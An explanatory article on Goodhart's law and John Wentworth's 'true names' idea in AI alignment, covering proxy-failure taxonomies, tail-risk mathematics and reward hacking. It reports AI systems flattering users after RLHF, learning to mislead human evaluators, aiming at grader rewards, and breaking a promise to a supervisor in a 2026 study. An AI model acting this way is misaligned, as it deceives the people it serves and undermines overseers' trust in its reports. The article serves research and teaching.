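# "True names" in AI alignment: definitions meant to hold under strong optimization

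## Why do measures fail when they become targets?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend. This is difficult largely because developers cannot give a machine an intention directly. Instead, they choose something they can compute, such as a score or a set of ratings, and search for a system that does well by that standard. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) argued that such stand-ins will not be good enough for very capable systems. He argued that alignment needs "true names", meaning mathematical definitions of concepts like goals or human values that keep working however hard something optimizes against them. His argument rests on an older observation from economics about measures and targets.

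A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one wants, as exam results are for learning. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process searches for and selects outcomes that score high on a target. An employer who compares three job applications applies a little of it, while an algorithm that tries billions of small adjustments applies a great deal. Goodhart's law holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes the target of optimization. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Campbell's law, a similar observation that may well be older, holds that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions,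 the more that indicator corrupts the process it is supposed to monitor.

The usual illustration is a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded it for the number of nails it made, so it made huge quantities of tiny ones. When they switched to rewarding total weight, it made nails so heavy that they were closer to lumps of steel. Neither kind was much use. Wentworth tells this as a story, and it is best read as one, because it may owe as much to jokes as to any real factory. In the 1950s, for example, the satirical magazine *Krokodil* ran a cartoon of a single gigantic nail hanging from cranes.

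The behavior behind the joke was real enough. Soviet lamp makers with plans in tons produced heavy chandeliers, and furniture makers with plans in roubles produced over-large sofas. The economic historian Mark Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, calls Soviet production statistics a strong illustration of Goodhart's law, because officials at every level used the same figures both to describe output and to control it. By the official count, Soviet output in 1987 was 10.8 times its 1950 level, while the CIA put the multiple at 5.8. (The two series count somewhat different things, so not all of the gap is distortion.)

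### Four ways for a proxy to break

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, noticed that people were using one name for several different failures, and he separated four of them in *Goodhart Taxonomy*. His later paper with David Manheim describes all four in the same setting. A system can be in many states *s*. The person in charge cares about a goal *G*(*s*) but cannot act on it directly, so they act on a proxy *M*(*s*), for instance by accepting only states where *M*(*s*) is at least a threshold *c*. Raising *c* is a simple way to apply more optimization pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between *M* and *G* to collapse.

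Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variant. The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise that happens to be high. If the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a candidate who scores ten points above average on the proxy will be only about five points above average on the goal. In Garrabrant's basketball example, height correlates with ability and directly helps, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who is much shorter.

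In extremal Goodhart, strong selection for a proxy leads to cases where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. In Garrabrant's geometrical version, proxy and goal rise together across a cloud of points, but the world allows only points inside a large circle around the average. Someone who draws a few points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value will usually do well on the goal too. If they draw an astronomical number, the correlation still exists across the cloud but no longer determines which point they keep. They will end up at the point on the circle's edge where the proxy is highest and the goal is only average.

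Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy by means that do not affect the goal. For example, someone who notices that good basketball players are tall might take up basketball to become taller. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own, who learns what the measure is and manipulates it. Aspiring professional players, for instance, might lie about their height. The related "cobra effect" is named after a possibly legendary episode in colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras.

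These mechanisms differ in how much warning they give. Regressional error is present wherever proxy and goal differ, and a careful statistician can often correct for it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write in *Embedded Agency* that the variants tend to appear in order as optimization grows stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. A proxy that passes every test under weak pressure may therefore still fail extremally under stronger pressure, because the tests never reached the region where it breaks. Adversarial failures are even harder to catch early, because adversaries have reason to behave well until testing is over.

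*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply, objects to the fourfold division on the grounds that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be of much use and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems right for practical purposes. With noise alone, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, although its true value tends to be lower than its score. In the other three variants, extra optimization can be wasted or make things worse. How far a target can be off before optimizing it does harm is a mathematical question, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of error in the target.

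### Where AI training meets the problem

Wentworth starts with a plan he calls obvious and stupid, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and an AI is trained to bring about the good ones. He deliberately states it loosely enough to cover reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Goodhart's law applies separately to the labels and to the goal the system learns from them.

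Human labelers reward what looks good to them. In daily life that is a fair guide to what is good, but under optimization pressure the two diverge. Wentworth compares the result to food arranged for Instagram, which looks beautiful but is awkward to eat and tastes mediocre. With far more optimization, he expects a "Potemkin village world", which looks wonderful to the labelers but has nothing behind the facade.

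A mild version of this failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account, lists a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely contributor. The ratings were probably not the whole cause, since the company thought that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because automated evaluations and trials with a small number of users had gone well. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

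*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) comes closer to isolating the cause by comparing models trained on an imperfect reward with models trained on a perfect one. The perfect reward was given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Training on it made the models correct more often, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Training on the imperfect reward raised approval much more, but evaluators also accepted wrong work more often. So the models had learned to persuade, and most of that effect went away with the perfect reward. This is fairly direct evidence that the labels are to blame. But the perfect reward was available only because a computer could check the answers, which limits where this fix can be used.

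Even with perfect labels, training selects a system by its behavior in the training environment, and more than one goal can produce that behavior. Wentworth's analogy is human evolution. Selection for reproductive success gave humans desires that used to go along with having children, and humans pursue those desires by whatever means they invent, including sex with condoms.

This failure is called goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a "proxy goal" as one that calls for much the same behavior as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behavior in some new ones. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. If the coin is somewhere other than the right-hand end in only one level out of a thousand, an agent that always runs right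 loses at most a thousandth of the reward, so ordinary training puts almost no pressure on it to change. The paper's remedy is to train the agent on the situations where it falls furthest short of the best possible result, rather than on average performance. This guarantees protection in the idealized limit, but in the paper's experiments it reduced the failure without always preventing it.

This kind of remedy may not work for one proxy, the approval of whatever scores the model. As *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out, a model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. More varied training does not separate them, because a model that correctly guesses the grader's preferences scores well everywhere. The researchers,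 from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

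The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader thus grew during training, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. These versions had no safety training, so the results do not show how a released model behaves. They do suggest that reinforcement learning by itself can teach a model to aim at its score, which is a clear case of Goodhart's law.

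### Deconfusion, the aim before 2022

Researchers at MIRI had worried about failures of this kind for years, and much of their response was conceptual, because they thought the field did not yet understand its own basic terms. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) called this work "deconfusion", meaning making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were in no better position. At twenty he was no cleverer than they had been, but he was no longer confused, because he could learn the better concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out.

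Soares saw a practical need for the same kind of progress in AI. The more powerful the optimization, the more precisely someone has to aim it, and he doubted that current ideas of "optimization" and "aiming" were good enough to support that precision. He admitted that he had to take care to avoid nonsense when explaining either word. He also could not say exactly what it means for a system to reason about the real world, as a hunter-gatherer does and a chess program does not.

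Embedded agency is one of MIRI's main research priorities. Demski and Garrabrant introduce it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sits outside it, sees it through a screen, acts on it through a controller and can hold the whole game in his head. Standard theories of rational choice describe agents like him. Emmy is playing real life. She is part of the world she is trying to change, smaller than it, and made of the same sort of stuff. It is unclear what it means for her to "choose" the best action, when she will take only one and that choice is itself a fact about the world. It is also unclear how she can reason about a world too big to fit in her head, and, if she builds a smarter successor, what it would mean for that successor to respect her goals. Goodhart's law comes up in this last problem, since anyone who delegates to something more capable has to give it a target.

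The 2018 program lacked a test for when a concept had become clear enough. Soares acknowledged that, for the moment, outsiders would have to recognize progress "mostly via abstract arguments", with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. He and his colleagues had views about which short-term results would count as signs of progress, but the definition of deconfusion itself sets no standard. It describes how well a person can think about a topic, not how well a concept holds up when something optimizes for it. In the nail story, the factory made thumbtacks even though the planners knew what a nail was, knew how to count one, and had set a coherent target.

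## What is a "true name", and why is alignment said to need one?

The Soviet planners needed a definition of "useful nails" that would still lead to useful nails however hard the factory pursued it. Wentworth calls this kind of definition a "true name", meaning a mathematical formulation robust enough to keep working as intended under a lot of optimization pressure. The phrase recalls folklore, where knowing a thing's true name gives a person power over it.

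Wentworth wrote *Why Agent Foundations?* for newcomers puzzled by some alignment researchers' interests. These researchers, including Wentworth, thought nobody would make much progress on alignment without first answering questions that sound like odd philosophy, such as what it means for a chunk of the world to do optimization. He thought the explanation mostly failed because it gave the abstract reasons for the research without conveying the intuitions behind it.

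### The argument

The argument is that a powerful AI will optimize strongly for whatever target it has, and that ordinary proxies break under that much optimization, while some mathematical formulations do not. People who want to align powerful AI should therefore look for robust formulations of the concepts their plans rely on.

Wentworth generalizes his claim about ordinary proxies from the plan of labeling outcomes as good or bad. He concedes that neither of the plan's failures, in the labels or in the learned goal, is obviously all that bad while the system stays close to its training conditions. Both become serious once strong optimization takes the system away from those conditions. Because the same weakness appeared in two separate parts of one plan, he expects to find it in other plans. One plan is a small sample, especially one he picked for being stupid, though he had others in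 mind and later wrote short replies to several of them.

Wentworth's claim that some formulations hold up is a reply to people who think that everything is an imperfect proxy and that nobody can ever escape Goodhart's law. He gives an example from information theory. If a device's stray radio signal has zero mutual information with the signals inside it, meaning that one gives no information about the other, an eavesdropper can learn nothing from the radio signal alone, however clever they are. One good example is enough to refute their view, but it does not show that the concepts alignment needs have equally good formulations. A sympathetic commenter on the post admitted that Wentworth had given no argument for that. Wentworth himself hedges, writing of the true name of human values "insofar as such a thing exists".

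Wentworth gave part of the reason for his optimism in a May 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Biologists find it useful to think of bacteria as having goals and models of their surroundings, and people think of markets and neural networks similarly. Wentworth argued that these intuitions must come from somewhere, and that whatever people can understand intuitively they can also understand mathematically. This seems more like a bet than an argument, because an intuition might also come from a loose family of cases that share no single formula.

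If the formulations exist, researchers could use them as targets for an AI or as tools for inspecting one. As a target, the true name of human values would potentially fix the problem of bad labels, and so might a pointer, something from which the right values could be derived automatically. A competitive market is a pointer because it leads manufacturers to make valuable nails even though nobody has written down what makes a nail valuable. Wentworth also mentions substitute targets such as "do what I mean" and corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown. For inspection, true names for "optimizer" and "goal" would let researchers look inside a trained system for an optimizer with a goal they had not intended. These definitions would need to be robust too, since training might otherwise favor systems whose bad goals the check misses.

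### From "precise" to "robust"

The post originally described a true name as a "sufficiently precise" formulation. A commenter objected that precision seemed far from the important feature, since true names are very general and precision is in one sense the opposite of generality. Wentworth agreed that he had been careless and changed the word to "robust". The change matters because a quantity can be perfectly precise without being a true name, as with the number of nails a factory makes. A true name can also be somewhat approximate, as long as it stays approximately right everywhere.

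The same commenter didn't think robustness to optimization was a good definition either. They thought it was a consequence of having a true name, just as being hard to push is a consequence of inertia and would be a poor definition of it. Wentworth basically agreed that robustness is not the true name of true names, though he thought it might be a sufficient condition. So the program's central term is still informal. People can use it to reject a proposed definition that fails under optimization, but it gives them little help in constructing one that holds.

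His second version of the definition is a little better in this respect. Since optimization tends to push things into new conditions, he also describes a true name as a formulation that "robustly generalizes as intended". This version also covers failures that occur because circumstances have changed, even when nobody is trying to exploit the definition. It also suggests that researchers can look for a true name by comparing different instances of a concept, since a formulation that generalizes well should appear in many of them. Both versions still include the words "as intended", so someone has to judge whether the mathematics matches what people meant.

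### Why the search moves away from values

One reader of the post understood why alignment might need a definition of human values, but not why this should lead to questions about abstraction or embeddedness instead of ethics. Wentworth replied with an imaginary dialogue. A philosopher starts describing a case where Alice and Bob both want an apple, and an alignment researcher interrupts to ask what "wanting" is. The philosopher suggests a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent prefers it. The researcher takes this to mean that, other things being equal, Alice will accept trades that get her the apple and refuse trades that lose it. The researcher concludes that she is optimizing to get the apple. The philosopher objects that wanting is not purely a matter of behavior, but does not press the point.

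The researcher then tries to write the case as a computer program and needs to know what the utility function takes as its input. In the standard theory, the inputs are random variables in Alice's model of the world. If *X* is the variable that stands for the apple, the theory defines a utility *u*(*X*), but nothing in the theory makes *X* correspond to an actual apple. Without that correspondence, a pattern in Alice's sense data that looks like having an apple might serve her just as well as a real one. The philosopher never gets to ask the ethical question, because questions about optimization, world models and how a thought can be about a thing come up first.

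Another reader suspected that the researcher was being pedantic. A programmer could represent the apple as an object with a single property, its owner, and give Alice a utility of one when she is the owner. That would be fine for many ethical discussions, but it works because the programmer has already listed what the world contains, including the apple. An AI that acts in the real world has no such list, so something has to determine which parts of the world count as apples.

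Wentworth also had a historical reason for studying several concepts together. When Isaac Newton was working out basic physics in 1665, he could have measured force by how far it stretched a spring, but that alone wouldn't show that the measure makes sense in other situations. Confidence that it does comes largely from the relationship between force, mass and acceleration, *F* = *ma*, which holds up in experiment after experiment. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that researchers similarly have to work out intelligence, agency, optimization and world models more or less at once and check that they relate to each other as expected.

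Wentworth gave modularity as an example of a concept that does not yet have a true name. Modularity is roughly the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact little with each other. Researchers usually measure it in neural networks with a formula from graph theory, which Wentworth considers hacky but good enough to pick out very modular systems. A theorem built on the wrong definition will tend to assume a lot and prove little, because the definition will exclude some modular systems and include some that are not modular in the way that matters.

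### Would alignment fail without true names?

Wentworth raises two counterexamples to his own argument, in which people solved a problem without first finding its true name. Competition and reputation got nail factories to make good nails long before economists had robust mathematics for either. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it, looked obviously secure before anyone could prove that it was. He accepts that alignment might also succeed by accident. In the scenario he calls alignment by default, ordinary training would happen to produce systems whose goals match people's. He gave this roughly a 10% chance.

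He replies that people also got markets and encryption wrong by accident, repeatedly and often disastrously, and that it is rarely obvious beforehand which parts of a working system are essential. Societies survived those mistakes and learned from them, but alignment failures look fine at first glance, so without a true name people might discover them only when it was too late. He adds that there is plenty of evidence against succeeding by luck, because similar problems have not solved themselves, but he left that argument for another post.

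*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), a later account of his research strategy, makes the reply more general. Most technology improves by trial and error, so that process will deal with the problems people notice and have time to fix. The remaining problems are those people don't notice or have only one chance to solve. This also helps answer a reader's earlier question about why alignment should need true names when other AI researchers get by with loose notions of "agent" and "reward". Those researchers can usually tell when a method has failed and try a new one.

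This makes true names look very useful. To show that they are necessary, Wentworth would also need the premise that nothing else could expose or prevent the failures in time. How plausible that premise is depends on what people expect true names to do.

On a strong reading, an alignment plan is acceptable only if it can withstand unlimited optimization, and true names make that possible. The radio example fits this reading badly, because no engineer can reduce the leak in a physical device to exactly zero, and a designer who deals with the radio signal may forget that the device also vibrates. One commenter who pointed out the vibration concluded that if true names are supposed to make plans withstand unlimited optimization, the strategy is "kind of sunk".

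The same commenter defended a weaker reading. Before people switch on a powerful AI, they need some argument that things will be all right, and there are too many messy considerations to handle one at a time. Good definitions let them prove results from stated assumptions and then examine the assumptions. Wentworth called this basically right. He added that such a proof rules out large classes of unknown problems at once, and that if the result turns out to be false in practice, people learn that an assumption was wrong and may discover a problem nobody had thought of. Another commenter pointed out that the aim is to build an AI that is on people's side, which would not search for every tiny flaw in their plan. That lowers the standard considerably, but it assumes the builders get the AI's goals roughly right to begin with.

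The weaker reading seems much better, and Wentworth's endorsement suggests that it is close to what he had in mind. But it makes the need for true names a matter of degree, and another commenter argued for that view. On this view, there is a middle ground between alignment by default and finding the true name. What developers need depends on how early and how sharply the pressure on AI systems to resist correction rises as they become more capable, which is unknown. If there is no such pressure, alignment happens by default. If there is some, developers need stronger oversight of a fairly ordinary kind. They need true names only at the infinite extreme.

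*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a 2023 post by Sammy Martin, presents a similar view as a scale, ranking levels by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI. At level 2, careful training on human feedback is enough. Level 4 requires methods that help people supervise work they could not judge unaided, and level 6 adds tools for looking inside the system. At level 7 those tools fail too, but researchers can still contain dangerous systems and learn from experiments on them. Theory worked out in advance becomes essential only at level 8, where dangerous behavior appears too fast for anyone to respond, or only after deployment. Level 9 requires abandoning deep learning altogether, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. The levels are only a ranking, so counting them doesn't show how likely it is that theory will be essential. Even at level 8, the theory needed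 is an understanding of how AI systems generalize, which true names might or might not provide.

People also disagree about how powerful an aligned AI has to be before it makes the world safer. According to the post, Jan Leike and colleagues think there is no known solution that works for arbitrarily capable systems, but that it would be enough to align an AI that can automate alignment research. Wentworth responds in *The Plan − 2023 Version* by citing a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. He thinks people who hand the hard parts of alignment to an AI are like that client, and that improving their own understanding would help more than improving the AI. This is less of a worry when people can check the AI's answer, as they can with a formal proof. But a proof checker only confirms that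 a theorem follows from its definitions, so people still have to know whether the definitions are the right ones.

### A new aim for deconfusion

*The Rocket Alignment Problem*, an earlier defense of MIRI's research by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines a world where people want to reach the Moon but do not understand how rockets travel. Beth, who works on the problem, explains that everyone is confused about rocket trajectories, and she and her colleagues are trying to become less confused. This is a reasonable aim for a young field, but like Soares's account of deconfusion, it leaves open when they should stop.

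By Wentworth's standard, a concept is clear enough when its formulation keeps working under strong optimization, and anyone can refute a candidate by describing a system that satisfies it but lacks the property people cared about. Researchers can never confirm success by testing alone, because no experiment can apply unlimited pressure, which is one reason he puts so much weight on proof. The standard also changed the purpose of the mathematics. Defenders of MIRI's earlier work had said that its formal results were mainly meant to stop developers from "flying blind", and that formal verification was not a key motivation. By contrast, engineers would use a true name directly, as part of a target or an inspection. People are still looking for definitions that meet this standard. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, from May 2026, seeks a notion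 of manipulation that an AI could not game and that would survive a change in the AI's own concepts.

The idea also suggested an order for the work. If a definition of values depends on definitions of goals and world models, it makes sense to begin with those, and Wentworth's yearly plans show him focusing more and more on these prerequisites. The two main steps in *The Plan* (2021), which he wrote before publishing the true-names argument, were to sort out the fundamental confusions about agency and then build an AI that correctly learns human values and optimizes for them. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he no longer treated learning human values in full as the primary target.

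By 2023 the order of work had changed again. Researchers would first understand agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, work reliably. Then they would look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and redirect the AI's search toward it. Wentworth did not insist on this route. He looks for what he calls robust bottlenecks, subproblems that block many different plans and so are likely to block plans nobody has thought of yet. He suggests that someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 should have found ways to make prototypes quickly and to visualize the electric fields inside them, because those abilities would have helped with almost any design.

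Wentworth thinks the most robust bottleneck for alignment is abstraction, the problem of which structures in the world a wide variety of trained or evolved systems will come to use as concepts. Interpretability researchers often find that a unit they have picked, such as a single neuron, responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth takes this as a sign that they chose the wrong unit and need a principled way to find the right one. In the theory of agency, he would like a function that could detect whether a physics simulation contained something that copies itself, as a bacterium does. Most of the difficulty is in defining what counts as a copy. He estimates that 60–80% of philosophy consists of formulating intuitive concepts exactly. The question of what concepts are is so general that it comes up in many places, and this may also make it hard to settle. Corrigibility, which was a possible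 target in the 2022 argument, was now on a list of problems to take up after a "grand theorem" about abstraction.

Since then, Wentworth and a collaborator have developed natural latents, a mathematical account of some of the concepts that different minds should share. They spent three to four months trying to turn the theory into an image editor. The editor did not work very well, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake because they had learned so little from it. By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that the wider field would settle on a shared approach and speed up, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

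Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, keeps the same strategy and sees the same bottleneck. He describes natural latents as a major foothold and says he doesn't yet know what the next one will look like. He sees two ways to look for it. One is to start from physical systems and ask which summaries of them any observer would find useful. For a gas in a box, these are its energy, its volume and the number of particles, because collisions soon make other information useless for prediction. The other is to start from trained neural networks and ask how they represent patterns in their data, which he considers much less well understood. One reader replied that the approach jumps from a few examples to a general theory, the mistake for which Francis Bacon criticized Aristotle's followers, and that it would be better to study particular concepts in detail and generalize slowly. The reader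 admitted to not having followed the recent work closely, but the failed image editor gives the criticism some support, since it was the project's main attempt in those years to test the theory in practice.

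## How wrong can a target be before optimizing it does harm?

A reader objected that no real device leaks exactly zero information. Wentworth answered with a short proof that an imperfect target can be good enough if its errors are small everywhere.

### Small errors everywhere, or one large error

Let *G*(*s*) stand for how good an outcome *s* really is and *M*(*s*) for its score on a proxy, and suppose that the two never differ by more than some amount ε. An optimizer picks the outcome with the highest proxy score. The proxy overrates this choice by at most ε and underrates the truly best outcome by at most ε, and the choice scores at least as high as the best outcome does. So

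*G*(choice) ≥ *M*(choice) − ε ≥ *M*(best) − ε ≥ *G*(best) − 2ε.

The optimizer therefore loses at most 2ε, however many outcomes it searches.

Suppose four plans are truly worth 10, 8.5, 4 and −40, and a proxy with errors of at most 1 scores them 9.2, 9.4, 4.5 and −40.5. The optimizer chooses the second plan and loses 1.5 relative to the best plan, which is within the limit of 2 (twice the maximum error). If only the last score changes, from −40.5 to 12, the optimizer chooses the worst plan and loses 50, even though the other three scores are still within 1 of the true values.

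A proxy's average accuracy gives little protection against the harm from strong optimization. If the proxy badly overrates just one bad plan in a million, giving it the highest score, the average error rises by about 0.00005. Someone who takes the highest-scoring of ten random plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing the bad plan, but someone who searches all million is certain to choose it.

Wentworth argues that Goodhart problems arise because a proxy fails to generalize, not because it is approximate. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he applies this to the nail factory, where the number of nails stopped being even a rough guide to usefulness once the factory switched to thumbtacks.

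The proof also shows that the optimizer loses only if the proxy underrates the best outcome or overrates the one the optimizer chooses. Scoring a terrible plan as a thousand times worse than it is therefore does no harm.

### Random errors and their tails

The bound gives no guarantee when errors have no maximum size, as with normally distributed noise, where an error of any size will turn up in enough cases. Yet selecting hard on a proxy with this kind of noise still works. Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus an independent error, and someone keeps only the options that score above a threshold. If goal and error are both normally distributed with the same variance, then by symmetry each accounts for half of a high score on average. This gives the earlier rule that ten extra points on the proxy mean about five more on the goal, and it holds however high the score. Harder selection therefore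 keeps raising the average result on the goal, though by less each time. An option at the proxy's one-in-a-thousand mark is on average 2.2 standard deviations above the mean on the goal, compared with 3.4 at one in a million and 4.2 at one in a billion.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this to normal errors that are correlated with the goal. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, the expected goal among options that score above a high threshold *m* is about

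*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

The fraction does not depend on *m*, so when everything is normally distributed, a proxy that helps under weak selection also helps under strong selection. They call this case "benign" because the goal keeps rising, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options falls to zero.

But strong optimization can produce no gain if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected goal value of the selected options returns to its ordinary average as the score threshold rises.

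To see why, suppose the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³ (for *x* above 1), and compare an option worth 3 with an option worth 0. To pass a threshold of 10, the better option needs an error above 7 and the worse one needs an error above 10, so the better option is 2.9 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 1,000, they need errors above 997 and 1,000, so the better option is only 1.009 times as likely to pass, and passing is almost no evidence of value. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the better option is more than a hundred billion times as likely to pass a threshold of 10, and this ratio keeps growing as the threshold rises.

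The effect of optimizing the proxy depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's. If both have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the symmetry argument still applies and the goal still accounts for half of a high score on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that when both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an almost perfect guide to the goal among the top options.

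They also traced how the expected value of the goal changes as selection gets stricter. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected value rises and then levels off. If the error follows a power law instead, the expected value rises, then drops sharply, and ends up at the average of a random choice. As a rough guide to where this drop begins, they suggest that if proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend heavily on the goal having a maximum. In one example where the goal also follows a power law, with a thinner tail than the error, harm begins only when selecting about the top one in four million.

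All of this assumes that the error is independent of the goal, and without that assumption thin tails are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give a small example. The goal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about every option more than one standard deviation from the average, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of the rest. Nearly all the very high scores then belong to middling options that got lucky. As the threshold rises, the expected goal settles at 1 and stops growing. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but the better options within the noisy group need slightly less luck, and at high thresholds this pushes the limit to 1. The point stands either way.)

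When the error depends on the goal, optimizing the proxy can also do far worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, so the proxy looks equally reliable for good and bad options. But the error has a heavier tail for worse options. As optimization selects for higher proxy scores, those scores come increasingly from terrible options, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

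### Is harm the default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses these results to argue for a limit on how hard anyone should optimize general-purpose AI. It distinguishes two regimes by how the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring fraction of options changes as that fraction shrinks. The correlation falls to zero in the weak regime, where further optimization is useless, and becomes negative in the strong regime, where further optimization lowers the expected value of the goal, in the worst case without bound.

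These labels are not fully settled. When errors are normally distributed, the correlation also falls to zero, but optimization remains useful. Majka and El-Mhamdi instead define the strong regime as one where the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum, so the power-law example that returns to the average counts only as weak. The expected value of the goal seems better to track than the correlation, since a high correlation isn't valuable in itself.

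The argument for a limit starts from the gap between a model's behavior and its developers' intentions. Some gap always remains, because finite data, computing power and model size prevent training from perfectly satisfying the objective, and the objective is itself only a stand-in for what the developers want. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can measure the tail of this gap, because nobody can write down the true goal. They think the tail is unlikely to be thin, since human preferences are complex and the gap can grow in any direction that the objective leaves open. They conclude that the strong regime is a "plausible default" and that developers need to stop optimizing before they reach it, since no one can tell in advance where it begins.

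The first step is convincing but shows little by itself, because a gap that is small everywhere is harmless by Wentworth's bound. The conclusion therefore depends on the tail, and the argument goes from not knowing the tail to expecting a bad one. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Expecting a bad tail is not unreasonable, but it is a judgment about what AI objectives are like, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

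However, a little evidence suggests that the error in reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings, may be thin-tailed. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and so thin-tailed, but one, for random strings of text, was ambiguous. A thin-tailed score suggests a thin-tailed error but does not guarantee one, and both models were small by 2026 standards.

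If nobody can locate the point where optimization turns harmful, nobody can tell whether a proposed limit comes before or after it. The argument supports caution and watching for signs of harm, but it can't be used to choose a limit.

### When can two targets never conflict?

Another approach avoids probabilities and asks for a proxy that can never mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work in the setting of reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and a reward function determines each policy's expected total reward, *J*. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

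*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

A proxy reward function and the true reward function are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and unhackable if no switch does this.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that when all policies are available, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A constant reward is useless as a target, so a useful proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does.

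The reason is geometrical. A policy's expected reward depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state. One can picture policies as points in a space and each reward function as a slope across it. If two slopes run in different directions, some step from one policy to another goes up one slope and down the other. Such a step is always available because policies that choose actions at random fill the space between deterministic ones.

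For example, suppose cleaning each of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, is worth 1 to a house's owner, but a cleaning robot's proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only choose which rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable. It gives some plans of different value the same score, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. The two-room proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can choose by coin toss. Cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails is worth 0.5 on average to the owner and on the proxy, while always cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and 0 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse plan higher.

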